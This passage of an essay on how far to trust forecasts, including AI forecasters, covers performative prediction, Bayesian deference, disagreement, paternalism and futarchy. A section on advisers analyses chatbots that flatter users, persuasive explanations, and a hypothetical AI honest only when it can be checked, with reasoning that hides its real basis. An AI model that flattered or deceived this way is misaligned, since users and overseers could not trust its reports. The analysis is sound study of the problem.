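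Juan Perdomo and colleagues generalized this idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it makes the best predictions for the situation that its own use creates. They showed that repeatedly updating a model to fit the latest results leads to a stable one under certain conditions, mainly that people don't react too strongly. In the flood example, a forecaster who started at 80% and kept publishing the latest true chance would next publish 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and gradually settle at 50%.

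A stable forecast is accurate, but it may not be the best one for the town. Publishing 80% makes a flood less likely than publishing 50% does, so a forecaster who cares about the residents has a reason to exaggerate the risk. This would work only while they believed her, and anyone who checked her record would find that floods had followed only 32% of her 80% forecasts.

More than one forecast can also be stable. If a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, either a high forecast or a low one could come true. The treaty forecast could work this way to some extent, because donors who believe the 1% may give up and make a treaty even less likely. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency checks don't account for this.

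Sometimes no forecast is stable, meaning that it would still be right after it was published. Suppose the town's official will evacuate a district only if the published chance of deaths is above 50%, and evacuating cuts that chance from 80% to 10%. If the forecaster publishes 50% or less, people stay and the true chance is 80%, but if she publishes more, they leave and it is 10%. Simon's argument doesn't apply because the true chance drops suddenly when the forecast passes 50%. If each household decided for itself and some were more cautious than others, the response would be smoother and a stable forecast might exist.

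The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving one forecast for each action, such as an 80% chance of deaths if people stay and a 10% chance if they leave. These are causal forecasts, and both remain correct whatever the official does. They are also more useful to him, since he needs to know how much difference an evacuation would make.

### When a warning works

Forecasts can still be hard to check afterwards, even when there is a separate one for each action. Suppose the official receives this warning on 100 occasions and evacuates every time, and people die on 10 of them. If the town's records include only the 80% forecast, the system appears to have forecast deaths on about 80 occasions when they occurred on only 10. Its Brier score would be 0.58, far worse than if it had always said 50%. The evacuations prevented deaths on about 70 occasions, but these look like false alarms in the records.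 An official who stopped evacuating because of this record would soon see deaths more often.

The town can partly avoid this mistake by recording whether the river rose, since an evacuation doesn't affect the water. That shows whether the flood forecasts were accurate, but not how many people would have died if they had stayed. To estimate that, the town needs records of similar floods in which people stayed. Comparing those floods with the evacuations can mislead, because officials may have had good reasons to think they were less dangerous. Bail judges' decisions are hard to evaluate for the same reason.

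A forecast that people act on can also look better than it is. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that using a medical model can harm patients while the model still seems accurate.

Suppose a hospital treats everyone who has a certain cancer, and equal numbers of patients have slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. With treatment, 80% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive, compared with 40% of those with fast-growing ones. A model learns these rates, and doctors decide to stop treating anyone it gives less than a 50% chance of survival. Without treatment, only 10% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive. When a random survivor was compared with a random patient who died, the model used to give the survivor a higher chance of survival about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Now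 it does so about 85% of the time. The model has become better at distinguishing survivors from patients who die because doctors stopped treating some patients whom treatment would have saved.

Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, since the model forecasts 40% survival and only 10% of the patients survive. But good calibration doesn't show that a model is helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use hasn't changed patients' outcomes, so it didn't help doctors decide how to treat them. If the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours will fall to 10%. That forecast will be calibrated, and stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because doctors will keep withholding treatment and survival will stay at 10%. The hospital could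 discover the harm by comparing survival when doctors use the model with survival when they don't, ideally in a randomized trial.

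## When should a good record persuade you of something you find unbelievable?

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, proposed a thought experiment about an AI with an excellent record. He began with a real condition in which people who lose the use of their left arm after a stroke deny that anything is wrong with it. When a doctor asked one woman to move her arm, she said it belonged to her daughter. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that all humans have a similar blind spot about some simple fact, and that the AI has found it.

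Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has made about 200 claims at a probability of 99%, only two of them wrong as far as its programmer knows. She has inspected its workings and found nothing that would make it deceive itself or her. It now gives a 99.9% probability to something that every human denies. Yudkowsky wanted to know how crazy the claim could be before people stopped believing it. One reader would have accepted that all humans have tails they can't perceive, but not that 2 + 2 = 3.

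### What 200 claims can show

If the AI's 99% claims are perfectly calibrated, about two in 200 should be wrong, and the record matches that. But the record is short, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, using the usual 95% margin of error. Only the lowest end of that range would support a 99.9% claim, which should be wrong one time in a thousand. The record also contains no claims at 99.9%. To be 95% sure that such claims are wrong no more than one time in a thousand, the programmer would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors.

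A bigger problem is that the record can't measure how accurate the AI is on claims of this kind, because all 200 claims in it were ones that people could check. If the AI had said earlier that humans have tails, the programmer would have marked it wrong. One of the two recorded errors could even be a true claim that nobody can see is true.

Yudkowsky's readers argued about whether a better record would be more persuasive. One thought it more likely that the programmer had fooled herself about the tests than that everyone had a tail. Another replied that it would be very hard for her to be wrong about some successes, such as months of stock market profits made while she only watched. The response to this was that profits rule out an AI with no intelligence, but an AI could be excellent at picking shares and still have a fault that produces nonsense about human bodies.

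That answer seems right, and it applies to real systems too. The profits Preseen reports from the prediction market Kalshi are good evidence of how well it forecasts the sort of question people bet on there, but much weaker evidence of how well it would forecast a treaty with no precedent.

The programmer could ask for other predictions that depend on the strange claim. If everybody has a tail, for example, a pressure-sensitive mat should detect one when somebody lies on it. A few successes like this would be stronger evidence than another thousand correct claims about share prices, unless the blind spot also stopped people from reading the results.

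### Rare events and false alarms

A reliable source can still be wrong most of the time when it reports something rare. Suppose an alarm goes off on 90% of the nights when a river floods and on 5% of the nights when it doesn't. The table shows what to expect over 10,000 nights on two rivers.

| | Floods on 5% of nights | Floods on 0.1% of nights |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a flood | 500 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 9 |
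| False alarms | 475 | about 500 |
| Chance of a flood when the alarm sounds | 49% | 2% |

The alarm is equally good on both rivers. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, explains the difference:

New odds = old odds × (chance of an alarm if there is a flood ÷ chance of an alarm if there isn't)

Here the last part is 90% ÷ 5%, or 18, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a flood by 18. On the first river, that turns odds of 1 to 19 into 18 to 19, nearly an even chance. On the second, it turns 1 to 999 into 18 to 999, a chance of about 2%. To raise the second river's chance of a flood to even, an alarm would have to be about 999 times as common on flood nights as on other nights.

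It would be a mistake to conclude from this that we should disbelieve almost any sufficiently surprising report. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example of a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket has three numbers, which the holder adds up to see whether the total matches the winning number. A woman adds up the numbers on her friend's ticket and finds no match. Her friend does the same sum and announces that she has won. The chance of winning was one in a million, but Christensen thinks the woman should become far less confident that the ticket lost, provided her friend isn't joking.

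To see why, suppose each of them gets such a sum wrong 1% of the time, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. If the ticket won, the woman must have made a mistake, and the chance of both is one in a million times one in a hundred. If the ticket lost, her friend must have made a mistake that happened to land on the winning number, which has a chance of one in a hundred times one in a million. The two explanations are equally likely, so she should now give her friend about a 50% chance of having won.

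Before dismissing a strange claim, it helps to ask how often an error would produce that particular claim. On a quiet night, the flood alarm can be wrong only by going off, but a sum can be wrong in many ways, very few of which would produce a winning ticket. If the faults in Yudkowsky's AI produced random nonsense, they would be unlikely to produce a coherent theory about tails. Such a theory would be a less surprising error if the AI had learned from human writing full of stories about secrets that everybody has forgotten.

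### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation for the alarm would usually be wrong for an AI forecast. An alarm only reacts to the water, so whoever hears it has to account for how rare floods are. An AI forecaster normally starts from that rarity, so its probability already includes it.

Suppose an official's 5% estimate of the chance of a flood is just the historical rate, and the system's 20% forecast starts from the same rate and adds a river gauge reading. Readings this high are 4.75 times as common before a flood as when no flood follows, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. If the official then lowers the forecast to 12.5% because floods are rare, he has counted their rarity twice. If he instead looked at the gauge himself and multiplied the odds by 4.75 again, he would count the reading twice and end up at 54%.

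Forensic scientists often try to avoid this problem by reporting only how strongly their evidence favours one explanation over another, so that a juror can combine it with everything else she knows. Some scholars think the juror should adopt the expert's figure for the strength of the evidence. *The Influence of Validation Data* (2024) argues that she must still interpret it for herself, and that data from tests of the expert's methods should help her do so. An official would likewise need to know how the system had done on similar rivers before adopting its 20%.

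Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes trusting an adviser's information from trusting her judgement, meaning the way she draws conclusions from that information. Someone who trusts both should adopt her probability as his own. Someone who trusts her judgement but knows something she doesn't should adopt the probability she would give if she knew it too. In Elga's example, someone has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain, and a weather forecaster who doesn't know this gives a 5% chance of rain. He should try to work out what she would forecast if she knew about the seeding, rather than believe the 5% or ignore her.

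The official can do the same with the raised embankment. If the work cuts the odds of a flood by a factor of four, the system's odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 16, or about 6%. That is below his 10% threshold, so he would be right to let people stay at home, and he could explain why. He may not need to do the sum himself, because he can tell an AI forecaster about the embankment and ask for a new forecast. If the forecast hardly changes, either the embankment matters less than he thought or the system has handled the new information badly.

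Philosophers call evidence admissible if a person should go on deferring to the expert after learning it, as Gallow explains in *Local and Global Deference*. Evidence is normally admissible if it might be all the evidence the expert has. So if the official reads the flood records that the system has already used, he has no new reason to depart from its forecast. The embankment is different because the system didn't know about it.

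Copying an expert's probabilities exactly causes a problem when the expert doubts his own judgment. Suppose Alice is certain that Bob is the best judge of some question, while Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that Carol is better. If Alice copied all of Bob's probabilities, she would be only 80% sure that Bob is the best judge. Kevin Dorst and colleagues (2021) proposed a less demanding standard that doesn't require exact copying. If Alice learns that Bob's estimate is at least 70%, hers should be at least 70% too.

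Dorst and colleagues connected this standard to decisions. Someone meets it if she would rather have all her choices made, in pursuit of her own aims, with the expert's probabilities than with her own. In the cases they studied, this amounts to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as she is on any score that, like Brier's, rewards honest forecasts. She can also trust the expert in this way on just one subject. The official could ask himself whether he would let the system place every possible bet about the river for him. If he would agree only as long as the forecasts didn't surprise him, he doesn't trust it completely.

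### Absurd answers

Some limit of this kind is reasonable. Elga would believe his weather forecaster if she confidently predicted snow, but he would conclude that she had gone mad if she confidently predicted that it would rain eggplants. He thinks trusting an adviser completely, whatever her opinion turns out to be, makes sense only in highly idealized cases.

A single absurd answer can greatly reduce trust in a forecasting system. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system is broken, and that a broken system gives an absurd answer half the time, while a working one gives one only once in 10,000 forecasts. After one absurd answer, the chance that the system is broken rises from 1% to 98%. This happens even if the system has a long good record, because the initial 1% already takes that record into account.

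It is hard to tell an absurd answer from one the listener merely disagrees with. In another of Christensen's examples, five friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. In their past disagreements, the two have been right equally often. Christensen thinks the first friend should consider the two answers about equally likely. But if the other had got $450, which is more than the whole bill, she would hardly need to change her mind.

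The difference is justified because $450 fails a common-sense check, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic. Her confidence alone doesn't justify it, since she was also confident about the $43. She would have thrown out $450 if she had got it herself, and she has no reason to think her friend made the check. A forecast of a 20% chance of flooding would fail in the same way if the river had run dry, but not if it was merely lower than usual.

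Christensen draws the general rule from such cases that people should explain a disagreement without relying on the disputed reasoning. The official mustn't argue that the system made a mistake because it forecast a 20% chance of a flood when the chance is 5%, but he can point out that it used last year's map.

Elga argues that breaking this rule is a mistake. In his example, two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of them, often disagree about who won, and are never told the results. If one friend were entitled to be 70% confident in her own judgement each time they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements she could conclude that she had been right in about 70 of them and was clearly the better judge. That would be absurd, because she has learned only that they disagree. An official who loses a little faith in the system every time it contradicts him makes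 the same mistake, unless he also checks what happened on the river.

Some philosophers think this is too even-handed. Thomas Kelly argues that when two people disagree about the same evidence, what each should believe depends on who read it correctly, and that person has no duty to move towards the other's mistake. Giving equal weight to everyone as clever as yourself might also mean giving up most of your opinions on politics and philosophy, which Kelly's view avoids. However, his view is hard to use, since each side in a dispute thinks it read the evidence correctly. In the horse-racing example, the better judge can't tell from the disagreements alone that she is better.

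The official might say that 5% and 20% are both reasonable and leave it there. Christensen objects to this with a case about two doctors who have the same evidence about a dying patient. One gives a 65% probability to the diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. Christensen thinks the first doctor would be wrong to admit that her colleague's figure is just as well supported and then order the treatment based on her own. She should either find a fault in her colleague's reasoning or become less confident.

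How much a feeling of absurdity should count depends on how reliable it has been. Elga advises setting aside the details of the dispute and estimating your chance of being right in a disagreement where the other answer seems insane. That chance is usually very high. But if two friends have often found each other's answers insane, and each has had to back down about half the time, the feeling is no evidence of who is right. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a similar stalemate, in which the AI accuses its programmer of building a blind spot into it and she wonders whether her own blind spot kept her from noticing.

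An official could test his sense of absurdity by writing down every forecast that struck him as ridiculous, along with his own estimate. After a few dozen had resolved, he could compare his Brier score with the system's. People who know a subject well may find that their sense of absurdity is very useful. It has probably been less useful on AI itself, where even the best forecasters have repeatedly given low probabilities to things that then happened.

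### Advisers that flatter, persuade or deceive

So far we have assumed that the adviser's mistakes are honest, like errors in a sum. A good record is less reassuring if the errors depend on what the listener wants to hear, or on whether anyone will find out.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because companies train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that, in the worst case, a chatbot asked for its opinion will infer the user's opinion from past conversations and repeat it. Benchmarks don't usually test for this, because their questions come from a program or a website that has no opinion to agree with. A system could therefore have an excellent record and still give a worse forecast to an official who has made clear he doesn't want to evacuate.

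Flattery doesn't make every forecast less believable, though. Suppose the official has a flattering alarm, one biased toward the quiet night he hopes for. It goes off on only 50% of flood nights, compared with 90% for the earlier alarm, but also on only 1% of other nights, compared with 5%. Floods come on 5% of nights.

| | Honest alarm | Flattering alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood if it sounds | 49% | 72% |
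| Chance of a flood if it stays silent | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The flattering alarm's warnings deserve more belief because it gives them only when the evidence is overwhelming, though its silence is less reassuring. In general, a forecaster's tendency to please is a reason to doubt its welcome forecasts and, if anything, to believe its unwelcome ones. A user can reduce the problem by asking neutrally, or by asking twice and pretending to want a different answer each time.

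An AI forecaster usually explains its number, and people may be convinced because the explanation is well written. Suppose readers find a system's explanations convincing 80% of the time when the forecast is good and 40% of the time when it is bad. Being convinced then doubles the odds that the forecast is good. If a more eloquent system convinces them 80% of the time in both cases, being convinced no longer helps them distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. The system's forecasting record may be just as good as before, but it supports only the number. If the explanation makes a reader more confident than the record warrants, the extra confidence comes from the writing. One precaution is to ask the system to argue for a much higher or lower forecast and see whether that argument is equally convincing.

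A precise number can persuade people whether or not the system that produced it is accurate. Alexander says people often object to a human forecaster's 11% because they think nobody could know something so precisely, but he expects them to accept the same figure from an AI, since science fiction has taught them that machines think this way. A persuasive system could also make its record look better by convincing people that its failures were nearly successes. To prevent this, someone else should score the forecasts, using rules fixed in advance.

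Deliberate deception is the most serious case because a good record gives little protection against it. A system that is honest about everything and one that is honest only when people can check would have the same record on 200 checkable claims. If the programmer began with a 1% suspicion that she had the second kind, the 200 correct answers should leave her suspicion at 1%. She therefore should not be 99.9% sure of a claim that nobody can check, however long the record becomes.

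Yudkowsky removed this worry by supposing that the programmer could inspect the AI's reasoning. Nobody can do this fully with today's language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person wrote. The models produce written reasoning, but it can leave out what determined the answer, as when Li and colleagues' models seemed to use knowledge of later events without mentioning it. Reading it can expose a bad argument, but finding none is only modest evidence that the explanation is honest.

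Alexander is not very worried that AI forecasters will deceive users. He thinks they are safer than prediction markets, where some people make money by exploiting badly worded questions, because an AI isn't after the user's money. He suggests that AI could be allowed opinions on controversial questions if its method had proved best on forecasting benchmarks. This would help against flattery, since a system rewarded for accuracy gains nothing by agreeing with the user. But the benchmark test would work only for questions that resemble the ones on it. A system could pass and still behave differently on questions whose answers can't be checked, which include many of the questions people most want an AI's opinion on.

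### Three questions to ask about the treaty

Someone who finds a forecast unbelievable can ask three questions. What information do I have that the system lacks? Does its record cover this kind of question? Would I doubt the forecast if it had pleased me? The forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty to slow down AI illustrate these questions.

Alexander might well have had private information, because he knows people who are campaigning for the treaty. If one of them had told him that both governments were secretly drafting a text, which neither system could have found online, he would have been right to set the systems' forecasts aside. But he mentioned no such information. It would also have to be strong, because raising a 1% chance to 10% requires evidence that is 11 times as likely to turn up if the treaty is coming as if it isn't. Enthusiasm within the movement wouldn't be enough, because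 its members would probably be enthusiastic either way.

His doubts about the systems' record are much better founded, since nearly all their successes concern events a few months away. But how much these doubts should change his estimate depends on what he would believe without the systems. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that their methods are useless for a question like this, and he would otherwise put the treaty at 10%. His estimate should then be 5.5%, halfway between 1% and 10%. That is several times higher than FutureSearch's forecast, but it still means the treaty will probably never happen. To justify a much higher estimate, he would need a reason to start well above 10%, and he didn't give one.

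The agreement between the two systems should reassure him only a little. Both companies may have built on the same few language models, so the systems could share a mistake. Those models also come from companies that a treaty would restrict, which would matter if a company had slanted its model's answers, though nobody has produced evidence of that. Flattery can't explain the forecasts, because he was sorry to see them.

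Unlike the $450 share of the bill, 1% isn't an absurd answer. This kind of treaty has no precedent and would need two rival governments to accept strict inspections, so a competent forecaster could easily give it a low probability. The forecast shocked Alexander because of what it meant for his movement, and that shock isn't a sign that the system was broken.

He probably wouldn't have had the same doubts if the systems had given a pleasing answer, such as putting the treaty at 60%, even though the question would have been just as far outside their record. Treating the two answers differently isn't always biased, since a forecast that contradicts well-supported beliefs deserves more checking than one that fits them. But an objection to the systems' record should apply equally to both answers, because the record is the same.

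It is easiest to ask this question honestly before seeing the forecast. Alexander could have written down how much he would trust the systems on a treaty, and what he would believe without them, before asking for their forecast.

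## When should a forecast be acted on against people's wishes?

Suppose the official rightly trusts the system by the river, and its forecast of a 20% chance of flooding tonight is correct. He still has to decide whether he may act on it when people don't want him to.

A shopkeeper wants to stay in the district because he mistakenly thinks workmen raised the embankment beside his street last month. They raised a different stretch, and he would leave at once if he knew. An 84-year-old widower also wants to stay, but he knows everything the official knows. A flood would kill about one in ten of the people who stayed, so he has a 2% chance of drowning if he stays. He prefers that risk to moving to a shelter in another town, because he is afraid he would never come home. Upstream, some farmers want to keep a private earth bank that protects their fields by pushing floodwater towards the district.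 If they opened it, the district's chance of flooding would fall to 5%.

The shopkeeper's wish rests on a false belief, the widower has thought his through with full knowledge, and the farmers' wish endangers other people.

### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined an officer who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the man, Mill thought the officer could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what you want and the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

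The shopkeeper also wants to be safe and is wrong about how to do it. But the official has time to tell him about the embankment, so Mill's example doesn't justify carrying him off. Mill also thought that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person himself can judge whether he has a good enough reason to risk it. Other people may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Taken literally, this rules out forcing people to act on almost any forecast, because even a 95% chance of a flood is not a certainty.

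Later philosophers have put more weight on what the person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interfering with someone against his will for his own good. Suppose the man at the bridge speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. By the soft paternalist's standard, the official may stand in the shopkeeper's doorway and make him listen, whether the chance of a flood is 20% or 95%.

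A related view allows interfering with people when they are mistaken about facts, but not when they are mistaken about values. It would let us stop someone from jumping out of a window if he believes he will float to the ground, but not if he is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important.

People can reject a forecast without being mistaken about the facts. The shopkeeper's mistake is easy to establish because he can walk down the street and look at the embankment. If he had instead thought 20% was too high, the official would be relying on the forecast they disagreed about, and the official's case for overruling him would be no stronger than the system's record on similar rivers.

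The official may also have to give people forecasts they would rather not hear. Mill thought the law could make sellers label poisons, because a buyer can't wish not to know what he has bought. Forecasts are harder, since someone at risk of an incurable disease may well prefer not to know her chances. But people can act on a flood warning to protect themselves. An official who kept the 20% forecast secret to spare them worry would be a paternalist too, like a doctor who hides a diagnosis for the patient's own good.

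### A considered wish

The widower already accepts the forecast, so no warning will change his mind. The system can estimate his chance of drowning at 2%, but its track record is not evidence about whether staying at home is worth that risk.

Someone who judges actions purely by their results might evacuate him anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the answer depends on what we count as good for a person. If only health and a longer life count, evacuating him is clearly better. If making his own decisions is also part of what is good for him, forcing him out of his house harms him in a way that could outweigh a 2% risk of death. Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life was best "because it is his own mode". Followers of Kant often refuse to weigh the harm of overriding him against the risk at all, because they think we must always respect a competent adult's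 right to decide.

Another approach is to ask what people would agree to in advance if they were well informed. They might accept a law that makes them wear seat belts, because they know they tend to give too little weight to the future. They might also agree to let an official carry them out of their homes if they were feverish and confused. They would be much less likely to agree to be carried out for every 2% risk, including risks they had thought about carefully.

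### When other people bear the risk

The widower's choice would be harder to defend if firefighters had to risk their lives to fetch him. Mill held that people are answerable to society for actions that harm others' interests, and that a probability of harm can justify interference. The farmers' bank is a clear example, because the people it endangers have not agreed to the risk.

But Mill also warned that harm to others doesn't always justify interference. Whoever wins a competitive exam disappoints the other candidates, and few people think the state should prevent that. So the official has to compare what the district would gain from opening the bank with what the farmers would lose.

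At the earlier costs, a 20% chance of flooding justifies spending 1 million to evacuate. If opening the bank lowers the chance to 5%, it is better for people to stay, at an average cost of half a million. Opening the bank therefore saves the district half a million on average. If that would ruin crops worth 200,000, the district could compensate the farmers in full and still save money. If the crops are worth 800,000, opening the bank costs more than it saves, although the official might still object to making families leave home for the sake of a harvest.

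This comparison needs a causal forecast of what the bank does to the river, not just a record of floods in years when farmers built banks.

Mill thought governments were more likely to abuse their power to prevent harm than their power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some kind of wrongdoing easier. Better forecasting makes this worry more serious, since a system can put a probability on nearly anything a person might do. Mill opposed punishing drunkenness in general, but he would have let the law penalize a man for getting drunk if he had already been convicted of violence while drunk. That rule depends on the man's own past conduct, whereas a forecast may rest mostly on what similar people have done.

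### Following an authority that knows better

So far the official has needed a separate justification each time he overrules someone. The philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority is a general account of when we should let somebody else's judgement replace our own. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz revised the account and defended it against critics who thought it relied on too few ideas.

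Raz set two main conditions for an authority to be justified. The first, his "normal justification thesis", is that a person would act more in line with the reasons that apply to him by following the authority's instructions than by trying to work things out himself. The second, his "independence condition", is that acting on the right reasons is more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself.

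The shopkeeper's case meets both conditions. He wants to survive and save his stock, he is bad at judging the river, and there is no special value in judging it for himself. The widower's case may well fail the independence condition, because where to spend the end of your life looks like a decision you should make yourself, even if you make it badly.

The farmers are a more surprising case because an order to open the bank could help them act on their own reasons while going against their wishes. Raz was concerned with the reasons people have, which can differ from what they want, and the farmers have a reason not to flood their neighbours whether or not they care.

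This account suits forecasting systems because it allows authority to be limited to one subject. The official could follow the system about water levels and ignore it about everything else. But the account gives no method for weighing better decisions against the value of making your own, and the widower's case depends entirely on that comparison. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception can't convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. If the town has elected a council, many people would say the council has the right to decide about the bank even when an unelected expert would decide better.

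### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, objects to the inference that people who know better should therefore have power. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* sets out the argument Estlund opposes: some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them; some people are better at recognizing the better decisions; therefore those people should have most or all of the power.

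Estlund replies that being right doesn't give someone authority over others. People who have to obey a decision are owed a justification they could reasonably accept, and "she knows best" may not be one, because they can reasonably disagree about who the experts are or suspect them of serving their own interests. A hydrologist may be right about the farmers' bank and still lack the authority to open it. Estlund's argument still allows an elected council to open the bank because it believes her.

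John Danaher extends this worry to what he calls algocracy, in which algorithms organize public decisions in ways that limit people's ability to take part in or understand them. He argues that legitimate decisions require both participation and understanding, so growing reliance on such systems threatens legitimacy even when the results are good. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to any free space. The workers know why the system exists, but they can't find anything without it.

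Danaher thinks citizens should be told more than that a system usually gets good results, though they don't need every technical detail. The farmers should be able to examine the factors that matter and dispute them. An official who tells them only that the system is accurate gives them nothing to dispute, but if he says that the bank narrows the river by a third at a particular bend, they can bring a surveyor to check.

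Danaher doubts that this kind of openness will be easy. Companies keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems often can't explain their outputs, and each algorithm may depend on many others. He doesn't think human review solves the problem, because citizens would have to trust the few experts capable of it. Giving everyone an AI assistant to explain the other AIs might not help either, because it could teach people to defer. He points to chess teams that paired people with computers, where top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

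Danaher was writing before there were AI forecasters built on language models, whose forecasts come with reasons in ordinary prose. The farmers could dispute those reasons, but earlier tests showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually produced the answer. Claims the farmers can check for themselves, such as the width of the river, would give them a better basis for disputing the forecast.

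Danaher accepts that algorithms can help governments, for example by catching tax evaders whom overworked officials would miss, and that a carefully built one might be less prejudiced than a person. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of rulers' duties to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. This might weaken Danaher's case against an algorithm that governed alone. But it does little to help an official who uses an advisory system, because he has those duties himself and can't explain his decision properly if he doesn't understand the forecast.

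### Voting on values and betting on facts

One way to keep experts from becoming bosses is to let the public choose the goals and use forecasts to choose how to reach them. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this form of government in *Futarchy*, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". He assumes that governments often fail because they ignore people who know better, that we can tell afterwards how well a country has done, and that betting markets are very good at gathering information. He notes, for example, that the market for Florida orange juice has improved on government weather forecasts.

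In the river town, futarchy would work like this:

1. The elected council defines a score from 0 to 100 for how well the town is doing next spring, based on deaths, damage to homes and lost crops.
2. Someone proposes opening the farmers' bank.
3. Traders buy and sell contracts that will pay one cent for each point of the score. In one market, everyone gets their money back unless the bank is opened. In the other, they get it back unless the bank stays shut.
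4. If the price is 78 cents in the first market and 70 in the second, traders expect the town to score 8 points higher with the bank open. The proposal therefore becomes law, and the second market is cancelled.
5. In spring the council works out the score and pays the traders. If it is 74, anyone who bought at 78 cents loses 4 cents.

Organizations have tried the idea on a small scale. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, used such markets to rank 23 candidates for grants and funded the five expected to attract the most money to the network. That goal is much easier to measure than the welfare of a town.

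The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because he doesn't think values and beliefs separate so easily. The town's score, for example, leaves out the widower's wish to die at home, so a market could favour forcing him out. The council could add "respect for people's choices" to the score, but it would then have to decide how many points his choice is worth, which was the original dispute. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) considers 33 design issues, but no design can ensure that a majority's score leaves the decision to him unless the majority wants it to. A separate law protecting personal choices could keep the decision his.

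In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes a more technical objection, arguing that these markets produce conditional forecasts when decisions need causal ones. If traders think the council will open the bank only after hearing secret news of a storm, they will expect a bad spring whenever the bank opens, even if opening it helps.

The problem remains even if the market's price settles the decision. Dynomight imagines a market on two coins, where the coin with the more expensive contract gets flipped. A contract pays $1 if its coin is flipped and lands heads, and buyers get a refund if it isn't flipped. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it never does. Suppose traders will find out which before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and buyers will collect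 $1. If it never does, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. So traders should pay almost $1 for a contract on B, even though it looks slightly worse than A. When Bolton Bailey ran this experiment, traders did price B far above A.

Dynomight conceded that the experiment's prices were right by the time the market closed, when the decision was made, but also described a version with a random closing time, in which the market is as likely to close before the secret comes out as after it. A contract on B is then worth about 74 cents, and the market will often lead to the worse coin being flipped. The error would be much larger if B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, because its contract would still be worth 62 cents, more than A's 60.

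In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in both versions, because new information can arrive after traders set them but before the decision. He thinks governments can avoid this by announcing decisions just before making them and allowing insiders to trade. If the timing is uncertain, they can hold a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. Another solution is to make some decisions at random and count only the bets on those.

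These remedies answer much of the objection, but they are hard to apply to a flood. New rain measurements arrive all evening, so the town would need a series of markets, each with enough informed traders. Cheap AI forecasters could do the trading. Random decisions would let the markets forecast the effect of opening the bank without confounding, but the town would sometimes have to leave it shut on a dangerous night because of a coin toss. Futarchy's markets look more useful as evidence for the council than as a substitute for it, which is also how Dynomight recommends using them.

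### Values inside the forecast

Futarchy assumes that forecasts are free of values. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. Somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

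Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. They couldn't choose the right standard of evidence anyway, because they don't know everyone who will use their results. The flood example supports his view, because a system that announced only "flood" or "no flood" would apply one decision threshold to the whole town. With a forecast of 20%, the official and the widower can each apply their own.

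Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the claim that the evidence supports that number. For an AI forecaster, somebody must at least decide when it has done enough research. FutureSearch's system spent five minutes on the colds question, which is plenty for a curious blogger, but a government about to spend billions might want it to research the question for longer.

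Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values also enter earlier, when scientists decide what to count as evidence. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in rats. Experts looking at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out.

The same thing could happen with the river. Suppose that in 40 years of records, the water reached living rooms in two years and only cellars in four others. The base rate for floods is 5% if cellars don't count and 15% if they do. The official evacuates above 10%, so whoever defined a flood may have unknowingly decided whether he evacuates. Jeffrey's reply works for this example, because the system could give separate forecasts for cellars and living rooms. But the system can't do that for every choice made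 in collecting the data, and the official wouldn't have time to read all the forecasts.

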